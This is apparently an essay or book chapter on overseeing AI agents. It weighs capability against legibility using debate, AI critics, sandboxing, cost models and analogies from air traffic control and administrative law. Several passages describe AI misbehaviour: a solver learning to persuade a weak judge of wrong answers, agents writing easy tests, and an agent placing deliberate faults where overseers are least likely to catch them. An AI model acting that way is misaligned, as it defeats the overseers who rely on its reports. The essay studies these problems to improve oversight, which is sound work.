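De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean. The translation passed its tests, and the AI then proved that, for every possible input, compressing the data and decompressing it again returns the original. This guarantee is valuable, but a proof covers only what somebody thought to specify. A program that left all data unchanged would satisfy the same theorem without compressing anything.

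Translating ordinary language into a formal specification can introduce errors. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that the Lean version does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can therefore be valid without giving readers any assurance about the written argument. They also argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation in general. If they are right, someone will always have to compare what people meant with what the computer checked.

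### An ordinary task: changing a payment system

Most agent work begins with a request that nobody has specified exactly. Suppose a company asks an agent to add discount codes to its payment system and to retry payments that fail. The company can test the new program, but each test shows only whether the program works in the case tested.

| What the company wants | What a test confirms | What the test can miss |
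|---|---|---|
| Correct discounts | A £50 order with a 10% code costs £45 | Three £3.33 items cost £9.00 if the program rounds each discounted price, and £8.99 if it rounds only the total |
| Retries after a failure | A payment that the bank refuses once goes through on the second attempt | The bank takes the money but its reply gets lost, so the program charges the customer again |
| No unwanted changes | All the old tests still pass | The program now copies card numbers into a file that no test examines |

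More tests would help, but the number of cases grows quickly. With 20 currencies, 6 types of card, 5 kinds of discount and 4 kinds of failure, there are 2,400 combinations. If the company has 200 tests, each for a different combination, it has tried about 8% of them, and varying the order of events would add more cases. If the agent also writes the tests, it may choose easy ones, as the ordinary agents did in the MONA experiments.

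A formal proof could show, for every combination at once, that the program meets a specification such as never charging an order twice. But a program that never charged anybody would also meet that specification, and the proof would have to assume something about how the bank's computers behave, which the company does not control. No checker can settle the rounding question either, because the company has not decided how it wants amounts rounded.

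Passing tests can also make reviewers less careful. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people completing programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, or found evidence of the defect and misread it. In the payment example, passed tests could therefore discourage the review that would reveal the double charge.

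### Debate

Scalable oversight can be seen as an attempt to make checking easier for tasks like this one, where nobody has an exact specification. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides who is right. One model might claim that the new payment program is safe, and the other might reply that it charges customers twice when the bank's response gets lost. The judge then has to examine only that case, not the rest of the program. The method works if it is easier to defend a true claim than a false one.

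The most encouraging recent result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as judge. In ordinary training, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. In debate training, a critic argued against the solution before the judge decided. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that it won, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

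Under ordinary training, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because it was learning to persuade the judge of wrong answers. With debate, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% rather than 72.6%, and then held up for much longer. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment.

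Debate needed careful rules to work. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also stops a critic from explaining a complicated fault properly. The researchers also needed problems with definite answers so they could measure accuracy, but there is no answer key for a payment system.

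Evidence about debates without this training is less favourable, at least for AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific developments. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though guessing would have scored 50%. Hearing from a single adviser did not help. Most of the AI judges showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Some of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had fewer mistakes to correct.

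### Breaking a task into parts

Decomposition divides a task that is too hard to judge into parts that an overseer can judge separately. For the payment system, one reviewer could check the discounts, another the retries and a third the records.

In a small experiment in *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems either in one go or by first dividing them into three steps. An overseer could see all of the intermediate results when the model divided the problems, but only 37% of them when it did not. The model got every final answer right both ways, although such easy arithmetic could hardly have revealed a loss of accuracy from dividing the problems.

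The same research found that some errors spread further in longer chains of agents. Outright tool failures did not spread, but when an agent passed on something that looked fine but meant the wrong thing, the error reached about one later step in a three-step chain and nearly five in a seven-step chain. A reviewer who checks only one of those later steps could find that it follows correctly from the previous steps and approve it.

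Some parts of a task may be no easier to specify than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research into whether an AI system is safe, where one part might be deciding how much a particular experiment matters. Experts can disagree about that, but dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the original question. The paper's other concern is that mistakes in different parts may be related. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If all three rely on the same faulty measurement, it could be as high as 10%. An overseer who judges the tests one at a time cannot tell which figure applies.

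### AI critics

In a simpler method than debate, one AI model criticises an answer before the judge sees it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge. In three pairs, the critic made the judge considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less computation.

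In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference because it was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers, and because the judge checked the answers much less once it had a critique to read. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a developer should measure whether the critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before relying on this method.

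Another difficulty is that human judges may add little to an AI critic. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites an earlier study in which OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise found it hard to help people who know that a system is usually right. If the critic contributes nearly everything useful, the overseer's judgement matters mainly in choosing and testing the critic.

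None of these methods provides nearly as much assurance as a machine-checked proof. They reduce the number of errors that get through, but by how much depends on the judge, the task and the rules. Engels and colleagues estimate that with stronger agents, even debate would do little better than chance.

### Narrow permissions and reversible actions

An overseer doesn't have to judge what an agent is unable to do. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran the code in a sandbox, a closed-off part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. He could then know his files were safe without reading the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities took a similar precaution with the Riemann proof by running the checkers on an exported copy that contained only data, so that any malicious code in the original couldn't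 interfere with them.

The company in the payment example could let its agent work on a copy of the system with invented customers, so nobody would have to check whether the agent had misused real card numbers while writing the program. Permissions can also limit the damage once an agent is in use. If the agent may issue at most 20 refunds a day of up to £50 each, bad refunds can cost the company no more than £1,000 a day.

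Reversible actions need less review beforehand because the company can undo a mistake. It can restore the previous version of a program in minutes, but it cannot take back a leaked card number. Releasing a program gradually also limits the harm done before the company undoes a mistake. Suppose the company handles 100,000 payments a day and a new program charges customers twice for one payment in 500. Releasing it to everyone would cause 200 double charges on the first day, while releasing it to 1% of customers would cause about two. However, the company still has to notice the mistake in time, and two complaints are easy to overlook. If it misses them, it will extend the faulty program to everyone.

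These measures can greatly reduce the amount of review. If 140 of the 200 daily items in the earlier example run in a sandbox or are easy to undo, only 60 need review. At 12 minutes each, they require two reviewers instead of nearly seven. The agent can still use methods of any complexity inside the sandbox, so this restriction gives up less capability than limiting its reasoning or plans would.

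Somebody still has to judge the permissions. Reading customer records and sending email may each seem reasonable, but an agent that can do both can send the records to anyone. The system also has to enforce the limits, which OpenAI's system failed to do in the Hugging Face incident. The finished payment program eventually has to leave the sandbox, and then somebody has to decide whether it is good enough.

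### Correctness without understanding

Even a result that is certainly correct may lack what people wanted from it. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. AI can supply the solution without the ideas reaching people, and the signatories fear that mass-producing true statements this way could harm the field.

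Buzzard takes a similar view of the Fermat proof. People had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, and he says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the computer-checked version. By contrast, human experts have worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. One mathematician called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

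That example also supports the main reply to the declaration, that understanding can come later. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept arguments spread over thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb, and he expects groups to interpret AI proofs in the same way. Sernau's shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released five days after the original, suggests that AI can speed up this work.

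Understanding has practical value outside mathematics too. If a payment program works but nobody at the company can follow it, the staff can't easily adapt it when the law changes, or explain to a customer why a payment failed. They would have to ask an agent, and would be less able to judge its answer. Mathematicians can also wait to study a proof, because it has no effect while it sits unread, but a payment program handles people's money from the day the company releases it.

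## When is it worth giving up capability for legibility?

Even with tests, permissions and AI critics, somebody still has to judge part of a task like the payment system. The company may then have to choose between a more capable agent and one whose work its overseers can follow. It can compare them by subtracting the expected cost of uncaught faults from the value of each agent's work.

### A decision rule

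net value per task = value − fault rate × share of faults missed × loss from each missed fault

Suppose an opaque agent's work is worth £100 a task and overseers catch half of its faults. A more legible agent's work is worth £85 a task and overseers catch 90% of its faults. If each agent makes a fault in 1% of tasks, then over 1,000 tasks the overseers miss five of the opaque agent's faults and one of the legible agent's. Choosing the legible agent means overseers miss four fewer faults, but it gives up £15,000 of value over those tasks. That is worthwhile if each missed fault costs more than £15,000 / 4 = £3,750.

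| Loss from each missed fault | Net value of the opaque agent | Net value of the legible agent |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | £99.75 | £84.95 |
| £3,750 | £81.25 | £81.25 |
| £20,000 | £0 | £65 |

A less capable agent may also make more mistakes. If the legible agent's fault rate is 1.5%, the overseers miss 1.5 faults in 1,000 tasks. Choosing it then prevents only 3.5 missed faults, and the threshold rises to about £4,286. At a fault rate of 5%, the overseers would miss the same number of faults with either agent, so the legible agent would be the worse choice however much a fault cost.

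### What moves the threshold

A company doesn't have to make the same choice for all its work. If a fault in an internal summary costs £50 and a fault in the payment system costs £20,000, it can use the opaque agent for summaries and the legible one for payments. Other features of the task change the threshold itself:

| Change to the original example | Loss above which the legible agent is better |
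|---|---|
| No change | £3,750 |
| The company can undo half of the missed faults before they do harm | £7,500 |
| Automatic tests first remove 80% of both agents' faults | £18,750 |
| A stronger monitor catches 80% of the opaque agent's faults | £15,000 |
| Overseers raise more false alarms about the legible agent | about £4,150 |

Tests have such a large effect because they leave fewer faults for the overseers to find. A good specification can therefore substitute for legibility. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that agents work best in software engineering, where programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. They struggle most in fields such as law, where checking requires a qualified practitioner, and in long-term planning, where nobody has a correct plan to compare theirs with. Legibility is probably most valuable in those fields, since agents make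 more mistakes there and automatic tests catch fewer of them.

A stronger monitor has a similar effect if it works on the opaque agent. Once it catches 90% of that agent's faults, the legible agent no longer has an advantage. A monitor that improves oversight of both agents equally may change little.

The table assumes that overseers wrongly flag 10% of the legible agent's sound work and 2% of the opaque agent's, perhaps because the legible agent gives them more written reasoning to object to. Each false alarm costs £20 to investigate. Swapping the two rates lowers the threshold to about £3,350. These changes are small, but they leave out the review time that false alarms take away from real faults.

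### Where the rule breaks down

The company in the example knows both agents' fault rates, but a real company sees only the faults that somebody catches. In 10,000 tasks, it would record 50 faults by the opaque agent and 90 by the legible one, and could conclude that the opaque agent was safer. To correct the figures, it has to estimate how many faults its overseers miss, for instance by planting errors. Even then, if overseers catch 10 of 20 errors planted in the opaque agent's work, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, which would put the threshold between £2,400 and £8,700.

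Average losses are also hard to estimate when a few faults cause most of the loss. Suppose 999 missed faults in 1,000 cost £100 each and the other costs £5 million. The average is about £5,100, so the company should choose the legible agent. But if it tries the opaque agent on 50,000 tasks, overseers will miss about 250 faults, and there is a 78% chance that none of them will be a £5 million fault. In that case the company would estimate the average loss at £100 and wrongly choose the opaque agent, even after such a large trial.

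Deliberate faults are a different problem because an agent may concentrate them where overseers are least likely to notice. If overseers catch 95% of the legible agent's faults in nine tenths of its tasks and 45% in the remaining tenth, they catch 90% on average. But if all the faults fall in that last tenth, overseers miss 55% of them instead of 10%. Past fault rates are also little help, since an agent could behave well for a long time and then cause serious harm once. A developer who worries about this needs to know the worst-case catch rate and should limit the damage that one missed action can do.

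A company may also leave out losses that fall on other people. If a missed fault costs £10,000 but customers bear £7,000 of it, the company compares only its own £3,000 loss with the threshold and prefers the opaque agent, even though the legible agent is worth £25 more per task when everyone's losses are counted. Competition can strengthen this bias, and liability rules could reduce it by making the company pay the full £10,000.

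### Minimal Oversight

The decision rule treats the catch rate as fixed, as if the overseers could review everything. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a more formal theory of delegation that includes limits on review. Azevedo, an independent researcher, starts with a quality target and works out the least oversight that would meet it. The share of outputs that somebody must review is at least:

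(target − raw quality) / ((1 − raw quality) × catch rate)

Raw quality is the share of outputs that are right before anyone corrects them. In one of the paper's examples, raw quality is 55%, the target is 80%, and the reviewer catches and corrects 65% of the errors in the outputs reviewed. To reach the target, the reviewer must check 0.25 / (0.45 × 0.65), or about 85%, of the outputs. Of 100 outputs, 45 are wrong. A reviewer who checks 85 will see about 38 of the wrong ones and correct about 25, which raises the number of right outputs from 55 to 80.

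The reviewer from the earlier examples, who can judge 30 items a day, could therefore supervise about 35 items a day from this agent. With a target of 85%, the required share would be 103%, so no amount of review could meet the target. In that case, Azevedo advises delegating nothing until the designers have found a more capable agent, improved the correction or divided the task.

In the theory, legibility matters because it raises the catch rate, the share of an agent's errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose a capable but opaque agent gets 65% of its outputs right and the reviewer catches half of its errors. For 80% of the final outputs to be right, the reviewer has to check 86% of the agent's work, which again limits it to 35 items a day. A legible agent that gets only 55% right, but whose errors the reviewer catches 90% of the time, needs review of only 62% of its work, so it can produce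 48 items a day at the same final quality. In this invented case, the weaker agent gets more done because the reviewer's time is the bottleneck.

Azevedo also treats complexity as a cost. A designer can estimate how much room an agent system has to work without intervention:

buffer = best achievable quality − target − λ × process entropy

Process entropy measures how unpredictably the system chooses its route, tools and timing. A choice between two equally likely tools adds one bit. Each bit lowers quality by λ, about 0.02 in the paper's simulations. If the best achievable quality is 80% and the target is 50%, 15 such choices reduce the buffer to zero. Dividing the buffer by the rate at which quality declines over time estimates how long the system can run before people need to step in. For a partly realistic software workflow, the buffer was 0.064 and the decline was 0.012 per time period,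 giving an estimate of a little over five periods.

Process entropy is a poor measure of legibility, however. It counts only visible choices, so an agent that reasoned at length in its activations and then took one predictable action would count as simple. It also gives a harmless choice the same weight as a dangerous one.

Good correction can hide a weak agent, a problem Azevedo calls masking. If an agent gets two thirds of its work right and reviewers correct 70% of the rest, the finished work is 90% right. A manager who sees only the finished work might give the agent more freedom, or cut the review that was keeping quality high. In the paper's simulations, a policy that relied on corrected quality granted 36% too much authority. Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction, which would also help a company estimate the fault rates used in the decision rule.

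The formula for assigning work is less convincing. It assigns supervised work in proportion to s × √(s × (1 − s)), where s is the agent's raw quality. An agent's share is highest when s is 75%, so an agent that is right 99% of the time gets less than a third as much work as one that is right 75% of the time. Azevedo's reason is that review seldom finds errors in a very reliable agent's work. That would justify reviewing the agent less, but not assigning it less work.

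The theory assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that the catch rate stays constant, that steps fail independently and that agents don't adapt to the reviewer. It also has no term for severity, so a misspelt heading and a leaked database each count as one wrong output. Azevedo acknowledges most of these limits. The tests used synthetic data generated from the same assumptions, so they show that the formulas agree with the simulator, but not that the formulas describe a real workplace.

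### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has come closest to ranking control above capability as a matter of policy. It formed a superintelligence team in November 2025, and Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company would put human control first "at the expense of maximum capability". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the team, called accelerating at all costs a "crazy suicide mission". He still wanted faster innovation, but Cloud Wars quotes him as putting it second to a "non-negotiable human-centrism".

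On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) reports that the draft puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence or unchecked autonomy. Models would have to keep their reasoning visible and stay within the goals their operators set. Any agents they delegate work to would have to observe limits at least as strict. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) adds that models must communicate in ways people can understand and treat any breach of the code as a failure.

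Counting a breach as a failure can change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent finishes 95 of 100 tasks but breaks the code in 10 of them, while another finishes 88 and never breaks it. The first then scores 85 and the second 88. But overseers can only count the breaches they detect. If they notice 5 of the 10, the first agent scores 90 and ranks higher again.

One reason Microsoft gives in its draft code of conduct is the difficulty of containing and controlling superintelligence, which it calls "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced" (quoted in MediaPost, *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*, 2026). The company also cited recent hacking campaigns by AI agents as proof that there was no time to waste (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). In terms of the decision rule, Microsoft is treating the possible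 loss as too large for any gain in ordinary usefulness to offset.

That position is reasonable when the risk is losing control of a superintelligent system, but it is much harder to apply to routine work. An agent that does nothing is the easiest to control, so ranking control strictly above capability requires defining how much control is enough before capability can count. Microsoft was also not yet using the draft in training. It planned to revise the draft after a six-week consultation and use the new version to guide models from 2027.

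Baker and colleagues at OpenAI took a more conditional view. They wrote that developers may need to accept a monitorability tax, the performance lost by keeping the chain of thought readable, because it is hard to tell when a chain of thought has stopped reflecting what the model is doing. A developer who keeps the chain of thought readable knows roughly how much performance is lost, whereas one who lets it become misleading may not find out that the monitors have stopped working. The argument is strongest for restrictions that sacrifice little performance now and would be hard to restore later. It is weaker for a restriction that sacrifices a lot of performance in an agent whose mistakes are easy to see and undo.

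### The case for keeping the capability

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued the opposing case with a question he posted in 2020. A cancer patient can choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. Hinton asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. In this example, the more capable surgeon is also safer, because it fails half as often. Under the decision rule, if nobody can catch the AI's errors in time, the human surgeon is the better choice only if colleagues catch and correct more than half of the human's errors.

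Hinton's example depends on knowing the cure rates. A hospital can count how many patients recover without understanding how the surgeon works. But when an agent writes security software or judges whether another AI is safe, a failure may stay hidden for months, and a claimed 90% success rate may rest on the judgement of people who couldn't follow the work. Hinton's argument is therefore strong for tasks with clear, prompt results, but weak for many of the tasks where overseers most want legibility.

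The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths from disease, accidents and other causes that AI could have prevented. He was writing about AI progress in general and did not discuss legibility, but the £15 given up in the example could stand for a delayed medicine instead of lost profit. The rule can include such benefits in the value of the work, but it must also include deaths from missed faults, and Andreessen gives no reason to think these would be fewer than the deaths caused by delay.

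Other researchers hope for better monitors. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for methods that read a model's internal workings. He set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Even the most readable chain of thought leaves out much of a model's computation. If overseers could read that computation directly, developers would have little reason to give up capability for readable written reasoning.

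Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models, and did not conclude that developers can stop caring about readable reasoning in the meantime. Hoping for a better monitor also doesn't change the catch rate today. A company that expects to lose £10,000 from each missed fault should choose the legible agent now and switch once a new monitor has passed a test on the opaque one.

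Deciding how much capability to give up for legibility is easy when legibility comes from a setting, such as having a smaller model reason for longer. It is harder when developers have to choose a model design years ahead. If they reject latent reasoning and good tools for reading it arrive soon afterwards, they will have given up some capability unnecessarily. If they adopt it and the tools never arrive, overseers may have no good way to regain the legibility they lost. How much capability to give up therefore depends on how soon the tools are likely to work, and experts disagree about that.

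### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

All these positions assume that legibility reduces capability. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long disputed this. In 2018, an audience of AI researchers faced a choice much like Hinton's, and nearly all chose the robot surgeon. Rudin and Joanna Radin replied in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that nobody had shown why the robot had to be a black box. If an interpretable model is equally accurate, the threshold in the decision rule falls to zero, so any loss from faults missed in the black box is enough to favour the interpretable model.

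Rudin's claim is strongest for tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a meaningful fact such as age or income. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 100 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues matched its accuracy on data from Florida with three rules, which predict an arrest within two years if the person is:

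- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported a similar result in 2018. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right in about two thirds of cases, as was COMPAS. In a competition to predict whether people would repay loans, Rudin's team found that its interpretable model and the opaque ones it tried differed in accuracy by less than 1%.

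Rudin gives a general reason to expect this. If many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This tends to happen when the outcome depends partly on chance, because a complicated model then has few extra patterns to find. COMPAS and its rivals may all reach only about two thirds accuracy because nobody can predict arrests much better from such data. That makes the result useful for courts but a weak guide to tasks where greater capability leads to better answers.

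The accuracy lost by choosing a readable model can shrink as methods improve, as research on pneumonia shows. In the 1990s, a readable model learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. Patients with asthma did survive more often in the data, because hospitals gave them intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent them home. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same dangerous pattern without anyone noticing. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues used newer methods to build a readable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones on pneumonia data.

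Rudin's evidence applies only partly to agents. An agent that repairs software works with thousands of lines of text, and no short list of rules can do that job. The realistic alternative to an opaque language model is usually another language model, trained or restricted so that people can follow it more easily. Researchers have sometimes measured a large loss of capability from this. In the prover experiments, the more legible model kept only about half of the gain in accuracy.

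The three arrest rules are also the whole model, so a person who reads them knows exactly how it reaches every prediction, whereas a chain of thought leaves the model's internal workings opaque. Rudin warns against relying on explanations of this kind, because they can misrepresent what the model does. By her standard, an agent with readable reasoning would still be a black box, although its reasoning would be useful evidence about it.

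Rudin's argument does apply to parts of an agent's work. An agent that handles loan applications could collect the documents and extract the figures, then leave the decision to a short scorecard that anyone at the bank can check. The overseers would still have to verify the figures, but they would know what influenced the decision. Rudin also wants developers to test for a loss of accuracy before assuming there is one. For an agent, that means running the legible and opaque versions on the same tasks and measuring the quality of the work and the share of faults that overseers catch. A company that measures only quality can't tell whether the extra capability is worth having.

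## What happened when other institutions limited complexity or let it grow?

Companies have overseen AI agents for only a few years, but other institutions have long had to decide what to do when there is too much work, or it is too complex, for the people who check it. American air traffic control has limited the number of aircraft in each controller team's airspace since at least 1995. American courts let the work of government agencies become too technical for judges to evaluate, and checked the agencies' procedures instead. arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, tightened its limits in October 2026, after its moderators had fallen behind.

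### Aircraft limits in air traffic control

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides US airspace into sectors and gives each one a Monitor Alert Parameter, a number of aircraft that triggers a warning when predicted traffic goes above it. For more than 20 years, this number depended on how long aircraft typically spent in the sector. The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) includes these values:

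| Average time in the sector | Number of aircraft |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5 |
| 5 minutes | 8 |
| 6 minutes | 10 |
| 8 minutes | 13 |
| 10 minutes | 17 |
| 12 minutes or more | 18 |

Up to 11 minutes, the values match a simple rule, rounded to whole aircraft:

number of aircraft = average time in the sector / 36 seconds

If aircraft spend six minutes (360 seconds) in a sector, the number is 360 / 36 = 10. With ten aircraft present, a new one arrives every 36 seconds on average. The rule therefore allows every sector the same rate of arrivals. It is also the budget rule N × t ≤ T in another form, with each aircraft using 36 seconds of the controllers' attention while crossing the sector. Fan-out is similar, since a person can supervise more robots if each one needs attention less often.

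For a 15-minute flight, the rule would give 25 aircraft, but the FAA's table stops at 18. A ceiling makes sense if controllers can track only so many aircraft at once, however little work each one needs.

Staff can lower the limit when bad weather, turbulence or a failed navigation aid makes the work harder, so the limit reflects what controllers can handle that day. A fixed limit would be too high on bad days or too low on good ones.

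Exceeding the number triggers action but doesn't automatically close the sector. Under the current rules in the FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, traffic managers look at least an hour ahead, and preferably one and a half to two and a half hours. When they get a red alert, they must work out the likely effect and recommend a response, such as delaying or rerouting flights, to the affected controllers. The 2014 guidance advised acting about an hour before the expected overload. Controllers have to prevent an overload in advance because they can't leave an aircraft waiting in mid-air the way a reviewer can leave an AI agent's finished work until tomorrow.

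If a sector keeps getting alerts at the same time of day, the facility must look for a lasting solution, such as redesigning the sector or spreading out the traffic. If outside factors prevent this, a regional office takes over and has 60 days to send a draft plan to the national command centre.

### The trouble with counting aircraft

The warning system can misrepresent how busy a sector is. Gilbo, Smith and McKinney (2014), in *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*, explain that the system predicts a sector's traffic for each minute but uses only the busiest minute to decide whether to alert for a 15-minute period. Suppose the limit is 17. A sector with 18 aircraft for one minute and 8 for the other 14 minutes gets an alert, while a sector with 16 throughout does not, although it has nearly twice as many on average. The FAA's 2014 guidance partly corrected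 this by telling staff to act mainly on overloads that last more than about five minutes.

A count also leaves out what the aircraft are doing. Seventeen aircraft cruising in the same direction may need few instructions. If the same number are climbing and descending across each other's paths, the controllers have 136 pairs to keep apart. Afshar et al. (2016) reported criticism that the calculation was too simple, which implied that some sectors' limits did not match how much traffic their controllers could handle.

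The FAA came to share this view. In *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018), it announced that a model of controllers' workload would replace the table, which dated from 1995. The table ignored differences in workload and complexity between sectors, had not kept up with changes over time, and did not cover the combined sectors that controllers often use.

The FAA kept the number of aircraft as the trigger and changed only how it sets the threshold. This suggests that a threshold based on a rough count can be useful if staff can adjust it and the institution keeps improving it. It doesn't prove that the FAA's thresholds were right, and the FAA describes them as warnings of lost efficiency, not as the point at which a sector becomes unsafe.

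### The capability-accountability trap

Courts and legislatures have never had a comparable limit on the complexity of the government work they oversee. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) calls the result a "capability-accountability trap". Governments need expert agencies to handle complicated technology, but the more sophisticated an agency's work becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to judge whether the agency is acting lawfully and in the public interest. Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, uses "scrutability" to mean how easily outsiders can understand a decision and identify who is responsible for it, which is close to what legibility means for an AI agent.

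One of Caputo's examples is the American railway network, which grew from 9,000 to 166,000 miles of track between 1850 and 1890. Railway companies could charge some customers unfairly high prices, but courts and state legislatures lacked the expertise to work out a "just and reasonable" price for a particular railway. States also could not regulate journeys across their borders. In 1887, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose experts could examine the companies' accounts and collect national statistics.

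The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that Congress had not given the commission the power to set prices. Congress explicitly granted that power in laws passed in 1906 and 1910, and judges then had to review prices they couldn't evaluate. By 1913, the Court had settled on having judges check that the commission had followed fair procedures and had enough evidence on record, without deciding whether its conclusions were right.

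This let the courts oversee far more complicated work with the expertise they already had. A judge can confirm that the commission held a hearing without knowing anything about the cost of moving grain. But a fair hearing can still end in a bad decision, and Caputo points out that the courts could make agencies give reasons but couldn't ensure that the reasons were good. People who review AI agents can similarly accept a wrong answer because the agent's process looks reasonable.

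The same thing happened as government took on mass welfare programmes and then environmental risks. Congress passed a general law on agency procedure in 1946, and later laws and court decisions added requirements. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," during a 1984 case about air pollution.

Procedures accumulated because each round of reform added new ones and seldom removed the old. Caputo calls the resulting delay, expense and defensive paperwork a "scrutability tax". When the Environmental Protection Agency recently revised its standard for fine particles in the air, changing one number took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 public comments. The reviewer from the earlier examples would need about 23,000 days to judge them all at 12 minutes each.

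Many of the public comments that agencies receive are copies of the same letter, and agencies concentrate on the comments that could lead to a lawsuit. Companies that can afford lawyers and technical experts therefore get more attention than ordinary people, even though public comments are supposed to let everyone take part. The procedures that replaced judgement of agencies' decisions have also become too complicated for most people to follow.

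### Shrinking government or using AI

In recent years the Supreme Court has moved towards restricting federal agencies. In 2024, it stopped requiring judges to accept agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws. In June 2026, it ended the protection from presidential dismissal that Congress had given the heads of many independent agencies. Caputo sees these rulings as an attempt to make government small and simple enough to oversee, much as a company might restrict its AI agents.

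Caputo agrees that government has become too hard to understand but thinks shifting technical decisions to judges is the wrong remedy. The questions remain just as technical, and judges are less equipped to answer them. Restricting an expert helps overseers only if it makes the work easier to evaluate. A company that took a difficult decision away from an AI agent and gave it to a manager who didn't understand it would lose capability and gain little real oversight.

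Caputo hopes that AI will make complicated government work easier to understand. Earlier technologies, such as computer models, produced more material for the same few experts to read. AI could read the material, explain it in ordinary language and identify the assumptions behind its conclusions, so that judges and legislators could once again examine the substance of decisions. Caputo expects this to work best for large numbers of fairly routine decisions, such as benefit claims, and less well for technical rules that depend on uncertain science. AI could also explain a choice about values, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions, but it could not give the answer democratic legitimacy.

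Agencies would also use AI themselves, and Caputo proposes that they document each system's purpose, tests and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Judges would again rely partly on a procedure, but a good audit, unlike a hearing, would measure how accurate the decisions were.

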